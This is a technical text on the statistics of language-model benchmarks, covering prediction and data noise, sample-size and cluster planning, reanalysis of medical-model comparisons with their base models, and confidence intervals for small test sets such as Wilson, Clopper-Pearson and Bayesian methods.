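Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a benchmark. Setting the temperature to 0 turns every chance above one half into certain success and every chance below it into certain failure. This removes the prediction noise but triples the data noise from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total noise was already 1/4, so it stays the same, and the evaluator can no longer reduce it by averaging repeated answers.

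Lowering the temperature can also change the score. In Miller's second example, the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1. Its expected accuracy is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at temperature 0, because its chance is above one half on three quarters of the questions. On 1,000 questions, the standard error for single answers would fall only from 1.5 to 1.4 points, while the score would rise by more than 8 points. Temperature 0 makes sense only if the evaluator wants to study that setting.

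Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that models accessed through companies' servers still give varying results at temperature 0. The main reason, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), is that the number of requests a server processes together changes with its load. Some newer models do not offer this setting. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any temperature other than the default, according to LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to different companies' models.

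### Planning the number of questions

Miller's sample-size formula extends the power calculation to repeated answers and partial credit. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of independent questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

Here, δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and ω² is the data noise left after pairing, measured as the variance of the difference between the two models' average scores on a question. For each model, σ² is the prediction noise and K is the number of answers per question. If each model gives one answer per question, marked right or wrong, the middle bracket equals d − δ², where d is the discordant share, and the formula is the same as the one for McNemar's test.

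In the first example, there is no prediction noise, ω² is 1/9 and the difference to detect is 3 points. The formula gives about 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The value of 1/9 comes from the mistaken paired variance, and the correct value of 1/12 gives about 727 questions.

A larger problem with the rule of 1,000 is that it leaves out prediction noise. If both models answered each question only once, the same assumptions would require about 3,600 questions. That figure is probably too high for similar models, since it implies that exactly one of them is right on 42% of the questions. If that share were 14%, as in one version of the 70% against 72% example, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 1,200 questions.

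The second example has 198 questions and includes prediction noise of 1/6 for each model. Miller calculates that raising the number of answers per question from 1 to 10 reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With ω² corrected to 1/12, it falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points, and unlimited answers per question would reduce it to 5.7. Asking 1,980 different questions once each would reduce it to 4.1 points, with the same number of answers as asking 198 questions ten times.

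The noise values in these examples are invented. For a real benchmark, Miller recommends estimating them from earlier results with several answers per question. If the questions are clustered, the evaluator should use clustered versions of all three terms, and a trial run on part of the benchmark should include whole clusters.

### Planning the number of sources

Miller's planning formula can allow for clusters, but the paper did not check its predictions against real results. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, ran such a check with a related formula from survey research. If a benchmark takes V problems from each source, and ρ is the correlation between problems from the same source, the standard error grows by a factor of

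√(1 + (V − 1)ρ)

Qiu first used the grade-school math templates of GSM-Symbolic. A small mathematics model answered the problems, and Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 with the same mix of difficulty but different numbers of templates. The standard deviation of the score over 1,000 draws shows its actual chance error:

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation (points) | Ordinary 95% intervals containing the target score | Intervals from resampling whole templates |
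|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary intervals were about equally wide in all four cases, so with ten templates they missed the target about half the time. With ρ at 0.74, extra problems from the same template add little information, so going from five to ten per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

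To test whether an evaluator could have predicted this, Qiu estimated ρ from 15 of the original questions and made predictions for the other 85. The simple formula predicted that the standard deviation with ten templates would be 2.77 times that with 100, but it was 3.52 times. The prediction was too low because the sets of 100 used a large share of all the available templates, so they resembled one another and their scores varied unusually little. A formula that accounts for this gave 3.49. These are medians over 20 ways of dividing the questions, and individual predictions were off by up to 16%.

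The source of the tasks mattered less on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Qiu used the published results of 129 systems, for which the typical ρ was about 0.03. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of choosing them at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. Results from ten earlier systems predicted the typical increase to within 3%, and results from three were nearly as accurate. An evaluator can therefore often plan from existing results, although ρ varied considerably between systems.

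These experiments show that clustered standard errors are unreliable when a test has only a few sources, because they estimate how much sources differ from those few alone. With a single cluster, the deviations from the average cancel out and Miller's formula gives a standard error of practically zero. Qiu tested the equivalent bootstrap, which resamples whole sources. Its 95% intervals contained the target only 53% of the time with two software projects and never with one. Widening the ordinary interval by the simple formula, with ρ estimated from other data, raised coverage to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench and to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic sets. This worked less well when the score was the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, where coverage fell to 76% with ten templates.

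Not every grouping of questions calls for a correction. Qiu divided the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. Taking problems from only 12 combinations at a time nearly tripled the standard deviation, as if the combinations were shared sources. When Qiu instead kept the mix of subjects and difficulty fixed, the ordinary intervals contained the target 99% of the time.

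Qiu warns that automated systems that test many candidate models on small subsets could mistake noise of 10 points or more for a real difference. Pairing the comparisons, with all candidates answering the same problems, reduces this risk. If each model's score on ten templates had a standard deviation of 9.2 points and two models' scores had a correlation of 0.5 across subsets, the difference between them would also have a standard deviation of 9.2 points. At a correlation of 0.8 it would be 5.8 points, still more than twice the error of one model's score on 100 templates.

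## Medical language models whose reported gains became ties (2024 to 2025)

Developers often adapt a general language model, called the base model, to medicine by training it further on medical text, such as research articles from the PubMed database. They typically report that the medical version answers medical questions better than the base model.

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared medical models directly with their own base models and found that most were no better. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extended the study to more models, to questions about patients' clinical notes, and to models given extra training on each task.

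In the extended study, Jeong and colleagues also reviewed how the developers of nine medical models or model families had tested their own work. Six had compared their models with the base model, two had partly accounted for the effect of the prompt (the text that presents the question to the model), and none had run a significance test.

### How the study compared each pair

The 2024 study covered seven medical language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and two vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

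The language models answered multiple-choice questions from 13 datasets. MedQA has 1,273 exam questions and counts as two datasets because it has a four-option and a five-option version. MedMCQA has 4,183 questions, PubMedQA has 500, and nine medical subjects from MMLU have between 100 and 310 each. Jeong and colleagues left out MedQA for one model, Clinical-Camel, because its developers had trained it on part of that dataset, which left 89 comparisons. The vision-language models answered questions from eight image datasets, five of which had only 25 test questions.

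For each model and dataset, the procedure was:

1. Generate ten random prompt formats and add a standard one. The formats present the same question and options but differ in headings, punctuation, capitals and spacing.
2. Draw ten sets of three solved examples from the dataset's training questions.
3. Try all 110 combinations on up to 500 validation questions, which are separate from the test questions, and keep the best one.
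4. Run the model on the test questions with its own best prompt.
5. Draw 10,000 paired bootstrap samples of the test questions, calculate the medical model's lead over its base model in each, and take the middle 95% of these leads as the confidence interval.
6. Count a win if the whole interval is above zero, a loss if it is all below zero, and a tie if it includes zero.

If a medical model came with a complete recommended format, as BioMistral did, they kept that format and searched only for the best examples. They also tested the models zero-shot, with no solved examples, so that search covered only the 11 formats.

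Each model needs its own prompt because models can be very sensitive to prompt changes that don't matter to a human reader. On MMLU's clinical knowledge questions, the best prompt format for Clinical-Camel marked headings with asterisks and equals signs, while the best format for its base model, Llama-2-70B, used hash signs and colons.

### Few wins, and many losses that depended on the form of the answer

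With three examples in the prompt, the medical language models won 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and lost 38.2%. These averages hide large differences between models. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of datasets. In the last column, the models could answer only with the letter of an option:

| Medical model | Base model | Free answers (win / tie / loss) | Letters only (win / tie / loss) |
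|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 4 / 9 / 0 | 3 / 7 / 3 |
| Meditron-70B | Llama-2-70B | 0 / 9 / 4 | 2 / 9 / 2 |
| Clinical-Camel-70B | Llama-2-70B | 0 / 7 / 4 | 1 / 8 / 2 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama-3-8B | 1 / 8 / 4 | 1 / 9 / 3 |
| Meditron-7B | Llama-2-7B | 0 / 3 / 10 | 1 / 12 / 0 |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 6 / 7 / 0 | 1 / 12 / 0 |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0 / 1 / 12 | 1 / 9 / 3 |
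| **Total** | | **11 / 44 / 34** | **10 / 66 / 13** |

For the same free-answer results, the extended study reports 12.4% wins, 49.4% ties and 38.2% losses across all 89 comparisons. These rates differ slightly from the 2024 figures, which match the average of the seven models' separate rates. That average gives Clinical-Camel's 11 datasets as much weight as another model's 13.

Without examples, the medical models won 8 comparisons, tied 50 and lost 31. Some models did well in only one of the two settings. Clinical-Camel had three wins and one loss without examples, but no wins and four losses with them. OpenBioLLM-70B did better with examples, going from one win and three losses to four wins and no losses. Only BioMistral had more wins than losses in both settings, though its absolute scores were fairly low.

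The high loss rate depends on how the models had to answer. In the main runs, they wrote freely, and the scoring program marked an answer wrong if it did not match an option or seemed to choose several. Jeong and colleagues then repeated the test, allowing only option letters and taking the most probable one. Losses fell from 34 to 13, including from 12 to 3 for BioMedGPT-LM and from 10 to none for Meditron-7B. Many of the original losses therefore probably came from unusably formatted answers, which are a real fault in a product but weak evidence of poor medical knowledge.

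The number of wins fell only from 11 to 10, so the finding that medical training seldom produced a detectable gain is more robust than the finding that it often did harm.

The vision-language models mostly tied as well. With three examples and free answers, LLaVA-Med had one win, five ties and two losses against LLaVA, and Med-Flamingo tied with Open-Flamingo on all eight datasets.

### Two faults behind the inflated win rate

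Jeong and colleagues repeated the comparisons with two common shortcuts to see how earlier reports could have found such large gains. They gave both models the prompt that worked best for the medical one and declared the model with the higher raw score the winner. Without examples in the prompt, the medical language models' win rate rose from 9.4% to 70.5%, and the medical vision-language models' rate rose from 6.3% to 62.5%.

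This contrast changes the prompt and the rule for winning at the same time. The appendix also gives results with the medical model's prompt but with the significance test still in place, which makes it possible to separate the two steps. These are the win rates without examples:

| | Own prompts, with test | Medical model's prompt, with test | Medical model's prompt, raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
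| Six language models, free answers | 6.4% (5 of 78) | 37.2% (29 of 78) | 70.5% (55 of 78) |
| Seven language models, letters only | 16.9% (15 of 89) | 32.6% (29 of 89) | 68.0% |
| Two vision-language models, free answers | 6.3% (1 of 16) | 25.0% (4 of 16) | 62.5% (10 of 16) |
| Two vision-language models, letters only | 6.3% (1 of 16) | 12.5% (2 of 16) | 56.3% (9 of 16) |

The first row covers six models because the appendix omits Clinical-Camel from this part of the experiment. The 70.5% figure equals 55 of 78, so it apparently omits Clinical-Camel too. The published rise from 9.4% to 70.5% therefore seems to compare seven models with six. The extended study reports a rise from 9.0% to 74.2%, which fits 8 of 89 and 66 of 89. The two versions agree if Clinical-Camel had the higher raw score on all 11 of its datasets.

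In the first row, the unfair prompt and the lack of a significance test each added about 30 percentage points to the win rate. In the other rows, the lack of a test added more than the prompt did. But win rates with and without a test are not directly comparable, because two equally good models would each win about half of the comparisons on raw scores and only about 2.5% with a test at the 5% level. A 70.5% win rate on raw scores is therefore much less impressive than it looks next to 9.4%.

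Counting losses as well shows what each fault did. For the six language models:

| | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own prompts, with test | 5 | 43 | 30 |
| Medical model's prompt, with test | 29 | 38 | 11 |
| Medical model's prompt, raw scores | 55 | 0 | 23 |

(The last row assumes that no two raw scores were exactly equal.)

The prompt changed the result from far more losses than wins to far more wins than losses. Dropping the significance test then turned the 38 ties into 26 wins and 12 losses, which made an already biased result look more decisive.

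The prompt also had a large effect when it included three examples. With the significance test applied, giving both models the medical model's prompt raised the medical language models' wins from 11 to 21 and reduced their losses from 34 to 11. Clinical-Camel went from no wins and four losses to six wins and no losses.

In the extended study, Jeong and colleagues also compared the models without the significance test, while still letting each model keep its own prompt. With three examples in the prompt, LLaVA-Med's win rate rose from 12.5% (one of eight datasets) to 62.5% (five of eight). This made it appear better than its base model instead of slightly worse. Yet two equally good models would split eight datasets at least as unevenly as 5 to 3 about 73% of the time.

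With a significance test, Clinical-Camel and OpenBioLLM-8B each tied with its base model on more than 60% of datasets. Without the test, each had more wins and more losses, and still lost more often than it won. Omitting a significance test adds chance results in both directions, so it does not by itself favor the medical model, but a developer can then highlight the favorable results.

The two shortcuts inflated wins on clinical notes as well, from 28.0% to 60.0% without examples.

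### Chance in the choice of prompt

The bootstrap intervals include the variation from sampling test questions but not from choosing a prompt. For each of the nine MMLU subjects, the prompt search had only 11 to 33 validation questions, so one question was worth 3 to 9 percentage points. With 110 combinations to choose from, the best score on so few questions probably depended heavily on luck.

BioMistral's results show how much the choice of prompt can matter. With three examples and a separate prompt for each model, BioMistral beat Mistral in six comparisons and tied in seven. When Mistral used BioMistral's prompt instead, all 13 comparisons were ties. BioMistral's prompt stayed the same, so the change must have come from Mistral, which apparently did better with BioMistral's prompt than with the one the search had selected for it.

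The answer format may explain some of BioMistral's six wins. Its recommended format ends with an opening bracket, which leads directly to an option letter, and it had just one win when both models could answer only with letters. The six wins are therefore weak evidence of better medical knowledge. Repeating the search with different validation questions would show how much the result depends on the selected prompt.

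Jeong and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests, and noted that a correction would reduce the number of significant results. If every medical model were exactly as good as its base model, 89 tests at the 5% level would produce four or five false differences on average, about half of them wins. Some of the 11 wins may therefore be false, but false differences at this rate cannot explain the 34 losses.

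### What the ties can hide

The researchers set no equivalence margin, so the ties do not show that the models are practically equal. Demšar's objection to counting only significant wins also applies, because a small but consistent gain can be counted as a tie on every dataset if the datasets are small.

Suppose a medical model is truly 1.6 percentage points more accurate than its base model, and exactly one of the two answers correctly on 14% of questions. A significance test would detect the gain about 11% of the time on MMLU's 265 clinical knowledge questions and about 79% of the time on MedMCQA's 4,183 questions. Nine of the 13 text datasets have 310 questions or fewer, so the study could easily have missed gains of this size. On the image subjects with 25 questions each, it could detect only very large differences.

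Ties were less common on the clinical notes in the extended study. Jeong and colleagues compared ten medical models with their base models on three datasets of 1,422 to 3,458 test questions, with three examples in the prompt. The medical models won 8 of the 30 comparisons, lost 17 and tied 5, so the results did not favor medical training overall. Larger test sets should leave fewer ties, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

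Not every difference within a pair comes from medical text, either. Clinical-Camel was also trained on general conversations, and its base model had not been trained to follow instructions. With no examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel won on seven of eight clinical-note datasets and lost on none. Med42-v1, a medical model with the same base, won on six and lost on none. Jeong and colleagues warn that these gains may be overstated because the base model may not answer properly without examples. With three examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel won on none of three datasets and lost on two, although Med42-v1 still won on two and lost on none.

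The study also tested no base models newer than Meta's Llama 3 family, released in 2024, or larger than 70 billion parameters. All the questions had fixed answers, so the study did not test open-ended medical advice or summaries of patient records.

### Small gains after further training on the task

The extended study found clearer benefits after supervised fine-tuning, which trained both models in a pair further on a dataset's own training questions. To save computing power, Jeong and colleagues trained only a small set of added or selected parameters. They tried several training settings for each model and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data.

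After fine-tuning, the medical language models won 14 of 26 comparisons (53.8%) on the medical knowledge questions, tied in 12 and lost none, with an average gain of 1.6 percentage points. Even BioMedGPT-LM and Meditron-7B, which had lost most comparisons with three examples in the prompt, now won on three of four datasets. Their medical training had apparently helped in a way that prompting alone did not show.

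The rise from 12.4% wins with three examples to 53.8% after fine-tuning does not measure the effect of fine-tuning alone. The researchers had to leave out the nine MMLU subjects, which have only five training questions each. The remaining four datasets have 500 to 4,183 test questions, which makes smaller gains detectable. Fine-tuning also teaches both models the required answer format, which removes one of the main problems in the earlier comparisons.

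Medical models built on newer base models showed gains less often. The two OpenBioLLM models, based on Llama 3, together won 3 of 8 comparisons. The two Meditron models and BioMedGPT-LM, all based on Llama 2, together won 9 of 12. One possible reason is that newer general models already contain more medical knowledge. Jeong and colleagues note that public datasets used to train general models often include PubMed articles.

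The bootstrap does not measure how much the scores would change if the researchers repeated the training. Dietterich had described the same limitation for McNemar's test. Even so, 14 wins and no losses are hard to explain by chance, since two equally good sets of models would average fewer than one win across 26 comparisons. The gain is probably real, but whether 1.6 points justifies the cost of medical training depends on how the models are used.

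The benefit did not clearly extend to clinical notes. After fine-tuning, the medical models had 5 wins, 68 ties and 2 losses in 75 comparisons. Five of the eight datasets had only 105 to 358 test questions, so small gains may have gone undetected. The two vision-language models had one win, four ties and one loss on three image datasets, which is too little evidence for a general conclusion.

### Later comparisons (2025 to 2026)

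In *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?*, Dada, Koraş and colleagues (2025) compared 12 biomedical models with their base models on six clinical tasks, and 11 of the biomedical models did worse. They argue that earlier favorable results relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect clinical work. This count does not show how large the declines were, but it is consistent with the losses on clinical notes in the extended study.

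In *CareMedEval dataset*, Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues (2025) tested general and biomedical models on 534 questions from French medical exams about 37 scientific articles. No model gave exactly the right set of options on more than half of the questions. Because there are about 14 questions per article, a test for a difference between two models would need to account for clustering by article.

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, a 2026 comparison, found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored higher than its medical version, UltraMedical, on both of the paper's medical jargon tasks.

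 The tasks had 1,495 and 2,990 test questions, so a small test set is an unlikely reason for the missing gain.

Some newer medical models do improve on their base models. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports relative gains of about 17% for MedGemma-4B and 20% for BioMed-R1-8B. A 17% relative gain would raise a score of 50% to 58.5%, a much larger increase than the average after fine-tuning in the extended study. Results for images are more mixed. In *MMBU* (2026), which compares six pairs of vision-language models, the MedGemma and OctoMed models scored above their general counterparts in several biomedical fields, while Lingshu-32B scored below its counterpart in most.

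The benefit can also depend on what information the model receives. *MedMeta* (2026) asked models to write the conclusions of reviews that combine several medical studies. When the models received source material, neither experts nor language models acting as judges found a significant difference between MedGemma and the general model Gemma. When the models had only their training to draw on, the language-model judges rated MedGemma's conclusions higher (p = 0.004).

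Sensitivity to prompt wording was one of the main problems in the original comparisons, and medical training does not seem to reliably reduce it. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) compared matched medical and general models on reworded prompts and found no consistent advantage for the medical models, using paired randomization tests with 100,000 shuffles.

A medical model can also beat its base model without being the best choice. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Qwen3-8B, a general model without medical tuning, had the highest average score.

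## Small test sets and the dispute over the normal approximation (2025 to 2026)

Five of the eight image datasets in the medical study had only 25 test questions each. Tests of this size are common outside medicine too, because benchmarks have become harder and more expensive to write.

Strong models now answer most questions on older benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K correctly, so developers have turned to tasks that resemble expert work. Writing and checking each task takes an expert's time. Bowyer and colleagues give these examples:

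| Benchmark | Content | Size |
|---|---|---|
| CUAD | Contracts labeled by law students and reviewed by attorneys, at an estimated cost of $2 million | 510 contracts |
| SWE-bench Verified | Programming tasks | 500 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics, written with more than 60 mathematicians | About 300 |
| MLE-bench | Machine learning competitions | 75 |
| LiveBench | Frequently updated tasks in six categories | 55 per task on average |
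| AIME | A mathematics competition | 15 |

Reporting results by category makes the samples smaller still. FrontierMath has 23 categories, and some contain fewer than three problems.

### Scores near 0% or 100%

The usual 95% interval, the accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. The central limit theorem justifies this assumption when there are many independent questions. The approximation is poor when there are few questions and the accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, because scores can then vary much further in one direction than in the other.

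The formula also calculates the standard error from the observed accuracy. A model that gets all 25 questions right has an estimated standard error of √(1 × 0/25), which is zero, so its interval runs from 100% to 100%. Yet a model with a true accuracy of 95% would get a perfect score on 28% of such tests.

Slightly lower scores produce intervals that extend above 100%. A model that gets 17 of 20 questions right has an interval from 69.4% to 100.6%. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults when they applied the formula to real results from a 20-question test of tool use.

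A method's coverage is the share of test sets on which its interval contains the true value. For a single accuracy, binomial probabilities give the coverage exactly. Here is how the usual 95% interval compares with the Wilson interval, an alternative from 1927:

| True accuracy | Questions | Coverage, usual formula | Coverage, Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 25 | 94.9% | 92.3% |
| 70% | 100 | 95.0% | 93.7% |
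| 95% | 25 | 72.1% | 96.6% |
| 95% | 100 | 87.7% | 96.6% |

When a model's true accuracy is 70%, the normal approximation works well even with 25 questions, and slightly better than Wilson's method. When true accuracy is 95%, its interval misses that value on more than a quarter of 25-question tests, and it is still unreliable with 100 questions. Small tests are therefore most misleading when models score very high or very low.

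### Three better intervals for one score

The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each possible true accuracy instead of the observed one. It contains every value p for which the observed accuracy p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))]/(1 + z²/n)

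The interval is centered on the accuracy the model would have if the test had about four more questions and the model answered half of those extra questions correctly. This pulls extreme scores toward 50% and keeps the interval between 0% and 100%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution instead of the normal approximation. Its lower end is the true accuracy that would give a 2.5% chance of scoring at least as high as the observed score, and its upper end is the accuracy that would give a 2.5% chance of scoring at least as low. For 25 correct answers out of 25, the lower end solves p²⁵ = 0.025, which gives 86.3%. This method guarantees at least 95% coverage, usually by making the interval wider than necessary.

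A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which accuracies are plausible before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After s correct answers out of n, the updated distribution is

Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s)

and the middle 95% of it is the interval. Standard statistical software calculates all three. On a 25-question test they give:

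| Method | 20 correct | 24 correct | 25 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 64.3% to 95.7% | 88.3% to 103.7% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 60.9% to 91.1% | 80.5% to 99.3% | 86.7% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 59.3% to 93.2% | 79.6% to 99.9% | 86.3% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 60.6% to 91.0% | 80.4% to 99.1% | 86.8% to 99.9% |

The three alternatives differ by about two points at most. All of them show that a perfect score on 25 questions is compatible with a true accuracy below 90%.

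### The simulations

Bowyer and colleagues presented their case against the usual formula at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They drew 100 true accuracies at random from 0% to 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes, 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions (80,000 tests in all), and checked how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy. They repeated the experiment five times with different random numbers.

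With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap interval also fell short of 95%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every test set size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, reached similar conclusions from separate simulations with 10 to 250 cases. The usual formula and the basic bootstrap were the least accurate methods. Anglin also proposed fixing the bootstrap by adding one or two artificial successes and the same number of failures before resampling, so a perfect score no longer produces an interval of zero width.

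*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends Wilson intervals for AI agents that operate a computer, since evaluators may run each task only a few times.

The Wilson formula still assumes independent results. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), repeated trials shared a prompt and a game. Resampling whole groups of trials gave intervals for individual models that were typically 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals.

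### A Bayesian model for clustered questions

Bowyer and colleagues next simulated questions that share a source, such as a reading passage. Miller's clustered standard error also had poor coverage when the tests were small. Their alternative assumes that a model has an overall accuracy θ and a separate accuracy θₜ on each passage t, drawn from

θₜ ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

The passage accuracies average θ, and d controls how much they vary. The correlation between two questions on the same passage is 1/(d + 1), so a small d means strong clustering. The number of correct answers on each passage follows a beta-binomial distribution, which varies more than it would if the questions were independent.

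The prior for θ is again uniform, and the prior for d is a Gamma(1, 1) distribution, which has a mean of 1. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from their priors.
2. Give each pair a weight equal to the beta-binomial probability of the observed results.
3. Draw a new sample from these pairs in proportion to their weights.
4. Take the middle 95% of the values of θ.

This was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size. But the simulation assumed strong clustering, with an average correlation of about 0.6 between questions on the same passage. Qiu found a typical correlation of only 0.03 on SWE-bench Verified, where ignoring the clusters would do much less harm.

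The beta-binomial model can also describe repeated attempts at the same task. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) extends it to a mixture of beta distributions and reports that estimates from five attempts per task closely matched a reference based on 80 attempts.

### A Bayesian model for paired results

To compare two models on the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues need a prior for each model's accuracy and another for how similarly the models behave. They assume that each question gives model A a hidden number a and model B a hidden number b, and that a model answers correctly if its number is above zero.

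The two numbers follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered so that A succeeds with probability θA and B with probability θB. They have a correlation of ρ, so a positive ρ makes the models tend to succeed and fail together. The priors are:

- θA and θB are each uniform between 0 and 1.
- ρ = 2r − 1, where r follows a Beta(4, 2) distribution. This gives ρ an average of 1/3 and an 81% chance of being positive.

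For any values of θA, θB and ρ, the model gives the probabilities that A and B are both right on a question, only A is right, only B is right, or both are wrong. The weight of those values is the product of the four probabilities, each raised to the number of questions with that outcome. The remaining steps are the same as for clustered questions, except that the interval is the middle 95% of θA − θB.

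In the main simulations, every non-Bayesian method for paired results produced intervals with too little coverage on small tests. The usual paired interval and the Bayesian one performed very similarly when the two models had the same true accuracy, but the Bayesian interval was more reliable when their true accuracies differed.

If evaluators have only the total scores, Bowyer and colleagues suggest calculating a separate Beta distribution for each model, drawing many pairs of values, one from each distribution, and subtracting one value from the other. The share of pairs in which model A's value is higher estimates the probability that A is better. This method is simpler than a paired analysis, but it ignores that both models answered the same questions, so its intervals tend to be wider.

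### Four questions to none

Suppose models A and B answer the same 25 questions. B gets four right that A gets wrong, and on the other 21, both are right or both are wrong. B therefore leads by 16 percentage points.

Each draw in a bootstrap sample has a 16% chance of picking one of the four discordant questions, so the probability that a sample of 25 contains none of them is 0.84²⁵, or 1.3%. B has no lead in those samples. Because they make up less than 2.5% of the total, the 95% percentile interval, which is the middle 95% of the resampled leads, excludes zero and runs from 4 to 32 points.

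McNemar's exact test treats the four questions that only one model got right as fair coin tosses. The probability that all four favor the same model is 2/16, so the p-value is 0.125 and B's lead is not significant. The bootstrap understates the uncertainty because the data contain no question that only A got right, so resampling cannot produce one.

| Only B right, only A right | Lead (points) | Bootstrap 95% interval | p-value, plain McNemar | p-value, exact |
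|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 16 | 4 to 32 | 0.046 | 0.125 |
| 5, 0 | 20 | 4 to 36 | 0.025 | 0.063 |
| 6, 0 | 24 | 8 to 40 | 0.014 | 0.031 |

Under the exact test, B's lead is significant if B alone is right on at least six questions and A alone is right on none, which is a lead of at least 24 points. If A alone is right on one question, B alone must be right on at least eight, which raises the minimum lead to 28 points.

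If the two models were equally good and exactly four questions were discordant, the bootstrap would find a significant difference one time in eight. With three or fewer discordant questions, it would never find one. Its false-positive rate across all possible tests can therefore look acceptable even though it overstates the evidence when four questions are discordant.

### How far the objection reaches

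Bowyer and colleagues do not dispute that the usual formula is adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions. For a score of 70% on 1,000 questions, it gives an interval of 67.2% to 72.8%, and Wilson's formula gives 67.1% to 72.8%. Keller and colleagues also accept the interval around a simple average as valid for generalized accuracy. They get narrower intervals from a statistical model of question difficulty, which requires more assumptions.

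Bowyer and colleagues reply that the alternatives are just as easy to use and that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough. They deliberately avoid naming a cutoff. The "few hundred" in their title goes somewhat beyond their simulations, which stop at 100 questions. But the problem remains on large benchmarks for models with near-perfect accuracy. A model with a true accuracy of 99.9% would get a perfect score on 37% of 1,000-question tests, and the usual formula would then give an uncertainty of zero.

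A more serious objection is that Bayesian results depend on the prior. In the example with four discordant questions, an analyst who initially treated every possible split of such questions between A and B as equally plausible would get a 97% probability that B is better. An analyst who expected the models to be close, as if 18 earlier discordant questions had split 9 to 9, would get 80% from the same data.

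The priors for paired results are also less neutral than they look. Two accuracies drawn uniformly from 0% to 100% differ by 33 points on average, far more than the gap between most models that people compare. In the 70% against 72% example with 140 discordant questions, ρ is nearly 0.9, and the prior gives less than a 5% chance to values that high. These assumptions can affect the result with 25 questions, but with 1,000 the data outweigh them.

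The main simulations could not reveal this weakness because they drew the true accuracies from the same priors that the Bayesian analysis used, which guarantees that Bayesian intervals have the right average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues ran further simulations with mismatched priors, including some with true accuracies concentrated around 83% or 17%. The Bayesian intervals for a single score became too wide on small tests, but the excess width shrank as the number of questions grew. Their coverage was generally at least as good as that of the usual formula. A poorly chosen prior was a smaller problem in these simulations than the normal approximation, though a strong prior in favor of one model could still seriously distort the results.

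### Which methods evalstats recommends

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, introduced evalstats, a free program that chooses a statistical method according to the type of data and the number of questions. To set its defaults, Arawjo compared many methods on simulated results and on small samples from real benchmarks. These are the coverage rates of 95% intervals for right-or-wrong answers in the simulations:

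| Method | 15 questions | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One model's accuracy** | | | | |
| Usual formula | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| **Paired difference between two models** | | | | |
| Percentile bootstrap | 62.9% | 76.4% | 82.8% | 88.6% |
| Bayesian paired model | 98.6% | 98.0% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
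| Bonett-Price | 99.2% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 96.7% |

The Bonett-Price interval adds one artificial question that only A gets right and one that only B gets right, then applies a formula much like the usual one. In the example with four discordant questions, the interval runs from 2 points in A's favor to 32 points in B's favor.

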